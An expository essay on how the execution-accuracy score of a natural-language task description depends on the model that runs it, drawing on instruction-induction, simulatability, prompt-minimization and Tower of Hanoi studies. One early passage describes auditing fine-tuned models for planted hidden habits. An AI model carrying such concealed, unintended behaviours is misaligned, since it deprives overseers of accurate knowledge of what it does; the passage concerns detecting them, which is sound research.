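# How the score of a natural-language task description depends on the model that executes it

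## How a task description is scored by running it

A task description is a text in ordinary language meant to say what a task is. For example, "Convert the input word to its plural form" covers *cat* and *cats*, *life* and *lives*, and thousands of other nouns without listing them. Given a few inputs paired with their correct outputs, a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, can write a sentence meant to state the rule connecting them. To test the description, researchers often give it to a language model along with new inputs and count how often the model returns the correct outputs. A description given to a model in this way is also called an instruction.

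### What the sentences are for

Ordinary machine learning turns a dataset into model parameters, a long list of numbers that work but that nobody can read. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) suggested that learning might instead produce the sentence that best describes the data. A person can read that sentence and may notice if it relies on an accidental feature of the examples. In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) had the same aim for scientific datasets, including protein properties and brain recordings, where the hope is to find a pattern that no one has yet put into words.

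Other researchers want a sentence that describes a model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can leave a model with habits that its developers neither intended nor noticed. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes fine-tuned models generate descriptions of such habits. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an automated investigator questions a model and must then describe the model's fine-tuning in one sentence. The investigator's instructions illustrate the format with a sample answer about a model fine-tuned for clinical medication counselling.

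People also score task descriptions this way to get better work out of a model. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) automates the search for good instructions because people have little idea in advance which wording will suit which model. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) has the same aim but works from less information, writing an instruction from three example questions without their answers. For this purpose, the instruction doesn't have to be informative to a human reader.

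### Comparing or running

A grader who already has the right description can compare a proposed description with it. Honovich and colleagues did this for 24 small language tasks, using human-written references and BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. BERTScore scored empty phrases too highly. For example, "Write an output for every input" overlaps with the references because it has the form of an instruction, although it fits every task equally well. Shenoy and colleagues used a language model as the judge. An automated investigator equipped with their add-on made ten guesses about each of 56 models, and in 59% of cases the judge found the model's hidden habit among them. This kind of grading works because researchers had planted the habits. An auditor with an unfamiliar model or a biologist with a new dataset has no correct description to compare against.

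Running the description avoids this problem because it requires only inputs and their correct outputs. Zhou and colleagues compare the language model to a computer and the instruction to a program, which must be executed to learn how good it is.

Scoring a task description involves up to three roles, and one model often fills more than one of them. The writer is the model or person that produces the description. The selector is the model whose scores decide which of several candidate descriptions is kept. The executor is the model that receives the description and new inputs and produces the final outputs. Zhou and colleagues score every candidate on the model they want to control, so their selector is also their executor. Honovich and colleagues used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, as both writer and executor, and acknowledged that this might favour descriptions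 InstructGPT had written.

### The score and its missing argument

Execution accuracy is the share of held-out inputs on which the executor, given only the description, produces the right output. Honovich and colleagues, who introduced the measure, divide the examples of each task into two sets. The writer sees five pairs from one set and writes an instruction. The executor then receives that instruction with an input from the other set, and no worked examples. A script takes the first sentence of the output, puts it in lower case and checks it against the right answer, usually by exact match. They repeat this for 100 held-out inputs and take the average. In symbols, for a description *d* and an executor *e*,

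$$s(d, e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m\big(e(d, x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

where the $x_n$ are the held-out inputs, the $y_n$ their right outputs, $e(d, x_n)$ is what the executor produces from the description and the input, and *m* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (some tasks give partial credit). With *N* at 100 and a score near one half, the standard error is about five percentage points, so small differences between two descriptions mean little on a test of this size.

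The description and the executor are both arguments of this function, but papers often report *s(d)* alone. Honovich and colleagues write $I(x_n)$ for the result of prompting "a predefined language model" with instruction *I*, as if the instruction did the computing by itself. Zhou and colleagues fix a model at the start and then look for the instruction that maximizes $f(\rho)$, which omits the model. This shorthand is harmless as long as the model never changes and nobody reads the result as a property of the text.

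A test by Singh and colleagues shows how much the shorthand can hide. They ran correct, human-supplied descriptions of simple arithmetic tasks on four executors, and also ran the tasks with no description.

| Executor | Correct description (%) | No description (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6.7B | 54.0 | 16.3 | 37.7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 12.7 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT 20B | 76.1 | 8.5 | 67.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.0 | 28.4 | 47.6 |

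The same true sentences score anywhere from 12.7 to 76.1, depending on the model that executes them. The bottom two rows are perhaps more instructive, because their scores are practically equal but the description added 20 points more for one executor than for the other. The score depends on *e* by definition, so it will still do so with better models, although these are old and small by current standards and a modern one would presumably manage the arithmetic.

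### When the description is about a model

The same scheme can score a description of a model, except that the correct output is whatever that model does, including its mistakes. Simulatability is how well a reader of the description can predict the model's behaviour. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) allows the reader to be a human or another model. The readers were originally people, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recounts, and models were later used as cheaper substitutes.

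*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses a version of this test in which a person reads a model's explanation of one answer, forms a picture of how the model works, and uses it to predict the model's answers to new inputs. If the person says the explanation doesn't settle the answer for an input, that input counts as unsimulatable. Execution accuracy has no such option. When a description leaves a case open, the executor still produces an output, which counts toward the score if it is correct.

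A model that stands in for a human reader should ideally respond only to what a human could find in the text. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark of simulatability, describes the ideal predictor as capable, inexpensive and "effective only on human-legible explanations". This is hard to achieve. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, on a sample in which each classifier was right half the time. A reader that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, readers given only the task statement and class names scored above 0.7, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. Explanations then added little for three of the four readers, and for Llama-3.1-8B the pattern reversed. The readers had at most 15 billion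 parameters and did no extended reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. The advice to use several readers and report each separately seems sound either way.

### Four things that move the score

Cooking offers an everyday example of each. A recipe that gives the wrong oven temperature spoils the cake in nearly every kitchen. The fault is in the content of *d*, which is what it says about the task to a competent reader of the language. A faultless recipe for puff pastry fails with someone who has never rolled dough, because of the ability of *e*. Someone who makes pancakes every Sunday will make good ones from a card that reads only "breakfast", because of the executor prior, which is what the executor tends to do with the inputs before the description adds anything. A recipe in cups and sticks of butter works better for an American cook than for an equally good French cook, because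 of the fit between *d* and *e*.

The effect of a task description's content is easiest to see when nothing else changes. Singh and colleagues took the sentence "Return the ____ of the inputs" and filled the blank with the names of different operations. GPT-J and GPT-3 did each task well only when the blank held the right word. Smaller models failed with every word, so the description's content did not affect its score on them. The test covered four arithmetic tasks, which are about as favourable a case as one could choose.

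A model's ability to carry out a task description has several parts. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, compares stating the right item or process in one turn with acting it out over many turns. On one family of tasks, both models tested did better at stating than at acting, so knowing the rule did not guarantee carrying it out. On another family, one of the two models did better at acting. A model can also score low because it understood the instruction but got the answer wrong. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measures understanding separately from correctness by checking whether the answer is the kind the instruction calls for. For example, a model that gives the wrong country's capital has still understood that the instruction asks for a capital.

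A model's prior is easiest to see when the instruction is wrong but the model still does the task correctly. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot policies, models that turn a camera image and a written command into movements. In one group of tasks, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT fetched the right object 96% of the time after a command that named a different object, because it could infer the task from the scene. In another group, ten tasks share a single scene and only the command distinguishes them. There, every policy's success rate fell to zero when the command was wrong. Li and colleagues report the drop in success as a proportion of success with the right command. For OpenVLA-OFT, it is 2% in the first group and 100% in the second. They treat this proportion as an upper bound on what the command contributes, because a fluent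 wrong command can itself cause failures.

Fit is the hardest of the four to pin down, because it depends on both the task description and the model that executes it. The older policy in the same study, base OpenVLA, succeeded in 85.6% of attempts when the command was worded exactly as in its training and in 47.6% when it was paraphrased. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, which would mean that content explained part of the loss. But on the paraphrases that passed this check, the loss was within the margin of error of the original estimate. Further training on paraphrased commands improved the fit without any change to the texts. The policy then succeeded in 83.6% of attempts with paraphrases, and it did equally well on paraphrases withheld from that training.

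Chen and colleagues found a similar case among language models. Instructions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking raised the accuracy of two Mistral models by more than eight points each but lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They tentatively suggest that the instructions set out more steps than Flash Lite could follow. With only a short phrase to go on, Flash Lite had scored higher than either Mistral model on the same benchmark, so the problem was particular to the pairing rather than a general lack of ability. Statisticians would call this an interaction effect, and estimating one takes several descriptions and several executors. A single value of *s(d, e)* cannot be divided among the four.

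### Usefulness and content

People use this score to answer two different questions. One is whether the text is useful for making a model perform the task. The answer always depends on the model, so a description may be useful to GPT-3 and useless to OPT. The other is whether the text states what the task is. This depends only on the task and a competent reader of the language, so the answer stays the same when a new model replaces an old one.

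An engineer who wants a working prompt only needs to know whether the description is useful, but an auditor or a scientist needs to know about its content. An audit fails if the description gets another model to imitate the suspect model perfectly but the auditor learns nothing from it.

Singh and colleagues measured a description's closeness to the true description separately from its usefulness as a prompt. They judged closeness with a keyword check and ratings by four doctoral students, and usefulness by accuracy on various executors. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) takes its criterion for understanding from human annotators, who should do better with an instruction they understand than with a misleading instruction, irrelevant text or no instruction at all.

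Content can also outrun any finite test. Honovich and colleagues give the example of a sentence, "The coffee is too hot", paired with the output "The, too, hot". The task might be to list the words that contain a T, or to list the words of three letters. These are different claims about the task, yet on inputs where they agree even a perfect executor would give them the same score. (Five examples were usually enough to settle such ambiguities in their tasks.)

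Answering both questions by running the description relies on an assumption. Singh and colleagues call it a core assumption of their method that accurate prompts lead a model to assign higher probability to the correct output. Honovich and colleagues similarly expect correct instructions to score well, provided the executor is powerful enough. In both cases, the assumption is that a true description should score highly. Treating the highest-scoring candidate as an explanation requires the converse, that a high-scoring description is true. This is a separate claim, and Honovich and colleagues had already found exceptions to it in their own results.

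## Wrong descriptions that scored well in the first instruction induction experiments

Honovich and colleagues found these exceptions by reading the instructions they had scored. Their 24 tasks are simple enough that a person can check a description by reading it. For example, the right output is the first letter of a word in one task and a rating of how similar two sentences are in another.

### The experiment and its averages

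In the prompt that asks for a description, a fictional friend has received an instruction and five inputs and written an output for each. The prompt then lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was". The model's continuation counts as its description of the task. Honovich and colleagues drew 100 sets of five pairs for each task, so each model produced 100 descriptions per task. They tried eight models as writers, four sizes of GPT-3 and four of InstructGPT, and always used the largest InstructGPT as the executor. The executor answered 100 held-out inputs per description, so a writer's score on one task is an average over 10,000 answers.

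People also wrote descriptions from the same prompt. A control group supplied the human score. A separate group of college graduates wrote ten descriptions per task, and Honovich and colleagues kept only those that described the task correctly as the gold instructions.

| Writer | Execution accuracy | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| InstructGPT, second largest | 8.8 | 10.7 |
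| InstructGPT, largest | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Human control group | 66.4 | 60.0 |

The largest InstructGPT reached 65.7% of the human score for execution accuracy, and at least 75% on half of the tasks. Honovich and colleagues concluded that the ability to describe a task from examples appears only in a model that is both very large and fine-tuned to follow instructions. A few odd cases could hardly explain the 37-point gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3, so the averages support a difference between the two models, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular description. Honovich and colleagues also read the models' descriptions for five tasks. InstructGPT's most common descriptions were accurate for the first-letter and sentence-similarity tasks, but for the other three tasks, the scores did not reflect how accurate the descriptions were.

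### Pluralization

InstructGPT's most common description of the pluralization task, 24% of the total, was "Add 's' to the end of each word." This rule works for *cat* but fails for *box*, *city* and *life*. The executor often produced the correct plural anyway, and in one case it turned "life" into "lives". InstructGPT's descriptions of this task scored high, so the score alone would give the false impression that the model had stated how to form English plurals.

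The executor must have supplied the missing grammar itself. InstructGPT could already form plurals without a description, and did so correctly 99 times out of 100 when given five worked examples.

This repair is only part of the reason for the high score. Most common English nouns take an *s* in the plural, so the wrong rule gives the right answer on most inputs even when the executor follows it literally. Honovich and colleagues don't report how many of the held-out nouns were exceptions, so we don't know how much the repair raised the score. A test set made up only of nouns like *city* and *life* would measure this directly, because an executor that followed the rule literally would score zero on it.

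Whether a description counts as wrong also depends on how correctness is defined. In the 2023 version of the paper, Honovich and colleagues define a correct instruction as one that can guide humans to the expected output, and they use the executor to approximate those humans. A person told to add an *s* to "life" might well write "lives" too, so "Add 's'" could pass by that definition, even though it misstates the rule. The experiments didn't test this, because people wrote descriptions but only the model carried them out. Another of InstructGPT's descriptions, "Add -s to the end of each word to make it plural", is a milder case, because a reader can correct the faulty method from the goal stated in the same sentence.

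### Passivization

In the passivization task, the right output for "The authors supported the scientist" is "The scientist was supported by the authors". Ninety-eight percent of InstructGPT's descriptions amounted to reversing the order of the subject and the object. Following them gives "The scientist supported the authors", which changes who supported whom and counts as wrong.

GPT-3's descriptions had nothing to do with the task, yet they scored higher than InstructGPT's and almost as high as the human-written ones. The most common, at 24%, was "The friend wrote the following output:", which only continues the story in the prompt. According to Honovich and colleagues, this phrase apparently led the executor to rephrase the input in the passive much of the time.

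Neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT described the passive task correctly, but InstructGPT's description at least included the fact that the two nouns swap places. A person would learn something about the task from that description and nothing from GPT-3's. The scores rank the two descriptions in the wrong order, with GPT-3's nearly level with those written by people and InstructGPT's scored as a failure.

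The half-right description seems to have done harm. The executor could form the passive, since it gave 100 correct answers out of 100 when it had worked examples. An empty phrase left it to follow the executor prior, which happened to suit this task, while a definite but incomplete instruction led it to do something else. It is unclear why the model tends to use the passive. One guess is that there are few other ways to reword such short sentences without changing their meaning.

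The story about the friend might have caused InstructGPT's poor descriptions, so Honovich and colleagues later tried three other prompts. They checked five descriptions by hand for each of the four prompts, including the original, and found no correct description of passivization among the twenty. InstructGPT's low score on this task therefore reflected a real failure to describe the passive, while GPT-3's high score was misleading.

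### Antonyms

For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's descriptions were "Reverse the input" and another 11% were "Reverse the word". The executor took these literally and reversed the letters. Reversing "won" gives "now", but its antonym in the dataset is "lost".

InstructGPT probably identified more of what the five pairs had in common than such failures suggest. With five worked examples, the same model gave the right antonym 83 times out of 100. Honovich and colleagues also point out that "reverse" could be read as reversing the meaning, so the fault may lie in the choice of that one word.

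A low score for "Reverse the word" still seems fair. Someone who reads it and then sees "won" could easily write "now", so the description doesn't state the task. The executor did well with a clearer description. Zhou and colleagues later scored 0.83 with "to write the opposite of the word given", which matches InstructGPT's score from examples. The writer's prompt may also matter. In the hand check, one of five antonym descriptions was correct with the original story, and three of five were correct when the prompt showed the pairs and asked directly for the underlying task. With only five descriptions per prompt, that difference could easily be chance.

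The same model went beyond the literal meaning of "Add 's'" in the pluralization task but followed "Reverse the input" literally, which rules out a simple correction to the scores. If the model always followed the text literally, its score would measure the text fairly well. If it always repaired faulty descriptions, one could at least discount every score in the same way. Perhaps it carried out the most familiar task associated with each description, which was forming plurals in the first case and spelling backwards in the second.

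### What the gold ceiling can and cannot correct

Honovich and colleagues knew that the executor might fail even with a good description, so they also ran the gold instructions for comparison. On the sentence similarity task, InstructGPT matched the human rating only 15 times out of 100, even with five worked examples. A low score for a description of that task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a correct description scores. If the gold instructions score just as low, the problem is probably the executor or the answer key.

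Honovich and colleagues call the result an approximate ceiling, since the control group's descriptions scored higher than the verified gold ones on some tasks. They attribute this to variance in the executor.

A little algebra shows which errors the comparison removes. Suppose the executor is right on a share *a* of inputs when the description is correct, so that *a* is the gold score. Now take a wrong description that would, if followed literally, give the right output on a share *p* of inputs. Suppose the executor does as well on those inputs as it would with a gold instruction, and that on the others it gives the right answer in spite of the description at a rate *r*. The wrong description's score *s*, and its score relative to the ceiling, are then

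$$s = pa + (1-p)\,r, \qquad \frac{s}{a} = p + (1-p)\,\frac{r}{a}$$

When *r* is zero, the ratio equals *p*, whatever the executor's ability. A weak executor then lowers both scores in proportion, so comparing against the gold instructions corrects for its weakness. When *r* equals *a*, the ratio is 1 however wrong the description is. Running the gold instructions gives no information about *r*, because they contain nothing for the executor to repair.

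Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong plural rule works for 80% of nouns and the gold score is 0.95. With an executor that never repairs the exceptions, the wrong rule reaches 80% of the gold score. With one that repairs nine exceptions in ten, it reaches 99%. GPT-3's phrase about the friend is a more extreme case because it specifies no output at all, so *p* is zero and the whole score comes from *r*.

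*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) reports scores for both a correct description of a task and one that reverses it. Farajidizaji and Raina gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes multiple-choice questions about reading passages. One instruction asked for the correct option and another for an incorrect one, and they scored the answers to both against the correct option. The first can serve as the gold instruction, and the second as a description that gets the ordinary task backwards.

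| Executor | Told to answer correctly (%) | Told to answer incorrectly (%) | Second as a share of first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.2 | 69.0 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 81.1 | 80.6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.6 | 74.9 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.8 | 24.6 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 4.3 | 4 |

With either of the two smallest models as executor, the backwards description reaches at least 98% of the ceiling. These models also have the lowest ceilings in the table, so comparing with gold accounts for their weakness at the questions but not at all for their disregard of the instruction. The figures are averages over three wordings, and how often an executor overrides a description can depend heavily on the wording. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked the 9B model for the opposite of the true sentiment of financial news sentences, it gave the true sentiment 55.5% of the time on average, with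 a standard deviation of 45 points across the three wordings.

The largest model in the table nearly always complied, but I don't think this shows that a strong enough executor removes the problem.

An instruction to answer incorrectly is clear, whereas "Add 's' to the end of each word" looks like a clumsy request for plurals. A model can obey the first and still correct the second, as the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT did when it wrote "lives". *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models frequently fail to follow even explicit instructions when they go against convention, such as a strict ban on bullet points.

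Honovich and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a good enough executor, given the progress in instruction tuning. This progress helps with correct descriptions that fail because the executor is weak. It could lower or raise the scores of wrong descriptions, because a better model may follow them more closely but also has more knowledge to fill in what they get wrong.

### The case for execution accuracy

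Running a description is a better test of it than text similarity, the alternative that Honovich and colleagues considered. GPT-3 often wrote the kind of empty phrase that BERTScore overrates. Its descriptions reach 24% of the human level by BERTScore but 9.8% by execution accuracy. The lower figure fits better with their finding that GPT-3 showed no ability to induce instructions. Honovich and colleagues also expect execution to help with more complicated tasks, where comparison with reference texts becomes harder. Chen and colleagues still judge their instructions by the accuracy of the model that runs them, now on reasoning tasks and ciphers.

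GPT-3's descriptions scored below 10% on 20 of the 24 tasks. They approached the human level on only three: passivization, rewriting sentences in formal language, and picking the cause from two sentences. Honovich and colleagues attribute the last two results mostly to lenient scoring. In the formal language task, the scoring script gives partial credit for shared words, so an output can earn points by repeating much of the input. In the cause task, a guess is right half the time.

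Empty descriptions usually score low because few of these tasks resemble anything a model does unprompted. An executor given the word "cat" is unlikely to answer "a" unless it is told to extract the second letter. Passivization was an exception because the executor already tended to do what the task required.

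## Vague descriptions that succeed and correct ones that fail

The description "Add 's' to the end of each word" was wrong, but it scored well because the executor could already form plurals. A vague description can benefit in the same way. "Sort the list" doesn't specify an order, but a model that usually sorts words alphabetically will do well with it on any test where alphabetical order is correct. Conversely, a correct and complete description will score poorly if the executor can't carry it out.

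### Reading the task and carrying it out

Suppose the executor first settles on a task and then attempts it. It has read the description as intended if its output is an attempt at the intended task, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The expected execution accuracy is then

$$s(d,e) = P(e \text{ reads the intended task in } d) \times P(e \text{ carries it out} \mid e \text{ has read it})$$

The first factor depends on the text and on the executor prior. The second is the executor's reliability at the task.

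Suppose two executors, P and Q, receive lists of words. Given the description "Sort the list", P tries to sort alphabetically for 90% of the lists, by length for 5%, and does something else for the rest. Q tries to sort alphabetically for 50% and by length for 30%. Whichever order they try, P gets it right 98% of the time and Q 70% of the time. When the description is precise, such as "Put the words in alphabetical order", both always try the intended order.

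| Description | Correct order | Executor P | Executor Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sort the list" | alphabetical | 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| Precise description | alphabetical | 1 × 0.98 = 0.98 | 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 |
| "Sort the list" | by length | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.05 | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 |

Testing only on P would show little difference between the vague description and the precise one, but on Q the precise description scores twice as high. The last row pairs the same vague text with a different answer key, and P's score drops from 0.88 to 0.05. The text didn't change, so it can't explain the drop. P scored well earlier because it tends to sort alphabetically. Q, the less reliable executor, now scores higher than P because its tendency to sort that way is weaker.

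Information theory measures in bits how much a vague description leaves out. If an executor interprets the description as the intended task with probability *q*, the description is missing $-\log_2 q$ bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When the intended task is to sort alphabetically, "Sort the list" is missing 0.15 bits for P and 1 bit for Q. When the intended task is to sort by length, it is missing 4.3 bits for P and 1.7 bits for Q. The amount of missing information therefore depends on both the executor and the intended task.

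In this example, dividing the vague description's score by the precise one's, as in the comparison with the gold instructions, recovers *q*: 0.90 for P and 0.50 for Q. This works only if the executor always reads the precise description correctly and a wrong reading never produces the right output on the test. Short lists fail the second condition because two words of different lengths have the same order by length and alphabetically about half the time. For five words, the chance is about 1 in 120. Longer lists therefore detect wrong readings better, but they are also harder for the executor to sort.

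Changing the intended task is also a useful check outside invented examples. The probabilities a model assigns to the different readings of a text add up to one, so a vague description can succeed through the model's prior for one intended task but not for all of them. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle in a benchmark of 160 tasks for agents, which here are models that operate a computer or a simulated robot. Each task comes in three versions with the same goal and starting point but different rules, such as which letter case to use in a notification, so an agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one version.

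Without the rule, the agents succeeded at most 8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra completed 75.5% of the computer tasks when given one written version of each rule, but it succeeded with all three versions on only 38% of them. Ordinary unreliability could explain most of this drop, because three independent attempts with a 75.5% chance each would all succeed 43% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't mean that habit was behind half of the model's successes.

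### Requirements that nobody stated

Developers often leave things out of their prompts because they expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often this works. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the selection rotated so that they could compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without being told. A script or a language model checked the outputs.

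Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. Asking these models for a summary therefore adds almost no missing information, while asking for a weather warning adds much more. Developers don't seem to be good at judging which requirements they need to state. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts, the models met 65.2% without being told.

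These gaps can reopen when the model changes. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" when the prompt didn't ask for them. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, so a developer who checks a few outputs after each update could easily miss the declines.

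### Cutting a prompt down to what one model needs

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) tests how far a prompt can be shortened before each of six models stops understanding it. The original few-shot prompt has 1,749 characters, and its worked examples show how to break a request for a Python function into numbered constraints and combine these into a logical expression.

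Their method, delta debugging, comes from software testing, where programmers use it to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. It splits the prompt into segments, then tries each segment alone and the prompt without each segment. It keeps any shorter version that still produces the original output on two test requests, and does so again on a repeat run, so that a lucky success doesn't count. When no cut works, it divides the text more finely and tries again. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the result.

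The six models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters. Alfageeh and colleagues minimized the prompt separately for each one at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They removed 65.3% of the characters on average, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3%. Larger models generally needed less text.

They then ran every minimized prompt ten times on every model. The resulting transfer table gives a score for each pair of source model and executing model, including 30 pairs in which the two differ. At temperature 0, 22 of these 30 pairs produced output in the required form, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. At temperature 0.5, 28 did, with an average of 75.1%. These averages exclude the failed pairs. Counting those pairs as zero gives about 57% and 70%.

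The prompts below are those for which Alfageeh and colleagues report both the length and the average score on the other five models. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Source model | Temperature | Length (tokens) | Other models with usable output (of 5) | Average accuracy on other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 29 | 4 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
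| gemma-2-9b-it | 0 | 90 | 5 | 96.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 0.5 | 97 | 5 | 93.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 153 | 5 | 88.8 |

(The paper also gives 43% for the first row.)

The 63-token prompt has a perfect native score, which is its score on the model it was minimized for. That model, Qwen-2.5-32b, reproduced the right constraints in all ten runs. The prompt's transfer score, its score when run unchanged on another model, was zero on all five other models. At the higher temperature, the minimized prompt for Qwen-2.5-32b was 97 tokens long, and it worked on every other model. This pattern fits the reading factor. Minimization removes whatever the source model can fill in for itself, so that model still interprets the prompt correctly, but a model that fills gaps differently may need the missing parts.

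Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that longer minimized prompts transfer more reliably. The prompts from gemma and Mistral support this, since both became shorter and transferred less well at the higher temperature. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the 29-token prompt worked on four models and the 63-token one on none, and Llama-3.1-8B's prompt became usable on a fifth model after losing more text. With one original prompt and two test requests, it is hard to tell how much transfer depends on length and how much on which words were lost.

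This experiment shortened worked examples, not task descriptions. In the paper's illustration, minimization removed the sentence describing the task and left the outline of an example. An example shows the required format, whereas a description has to put it into words. The lengths in the table therefore don't measure how short an instruction can be before other models misread it. Minimization also tailors the omissions to one model, whereas a person who writes "Sort the list" leaves out what people usually take for granted, so an ordinary vague description might transfer better than these prompts did. Running the same procedure on instructions without examples would test this.

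### The cost of saying everything

Stating every requirement makes a vague description clearer but can make the task harder to carry out. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the stated requirements could fall by 19% when they increased the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19. The effect was greater for smaller models.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a more extreme test, in which five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as an exact closing sentence or a list of forbidden words. A script checked every rule. By 80 rules, no model produced an essay that satisfied every rule.

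A model that followed each of 80 independent rules for an essay 95% of the time would satisfy them all in fewer than 2% of its essays. Complicated task descriptions have the same problem under exact-match scoring, because one missed detail makes the whole output wrong. A more complete description can therefore score lower than a vague one, particularly if the vague one omits only what the executor would have done anyway.

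### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

The best-known example of a correct description failing comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

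*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this puzzle on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the solution wrong. The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The researchers then added the standard algorithm to the prompt: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. Accuracy didn't improve, and the collapse came at about the same number of disks. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding a solution.

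The two-factor model suggests why the algorithm made no difference. Instructions can improve the reading factor only if the executor lacks information. In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the original experiments, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though there were too few trials for a firm estimate. If the models could already write the program, the algorithm in the prompt gave them little or no new information, and the collapse must come almost entirely from carrying it out.

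Shojaee and colleagues addressed the suggestion that the models had memorized the Tower of Hanoi algorithm by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Supplying an algorithm again didn't help. But this algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries legal moves and backs up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi is therefore the better test of whether a model can carry out a known procedure.

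Lawsen's main objection is about output length. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that, but argues that the models cut their answers short to avoid writing long lists. In one replication, a model's output gave this as the reason for stopping. This could explain unfinished solutions, but not illegal moves near the start. In the original experiments, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

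*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits can't be the full explanation. The test may have added its own difficulty, because the model had to work out from each position how far through the solution it was.

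The same dispute revealed a cause of low scores unrelated to the executor. Some of the original river-crossing puzzles had no solution, as Lawsen pointed out, but the models still got zero for them. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to smaller puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could reliably solve some much larger puzzles, with 100 pairs of travellers, when the boat was big enough for a solution to exist.

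### How small errors become a collapse

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles. They again report abrupt collapses in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They argue that a model that was really following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse is a sign that it relies on brittle shortcuts.

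Their own formula gives a reason to doubt this. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. If the model gets each move right with probability *p* = 0.99, it solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. This constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks. The shape of the curve therefore isn't evidence that the models weren't following the algorithm, though this calculation doesn't prove that they were.

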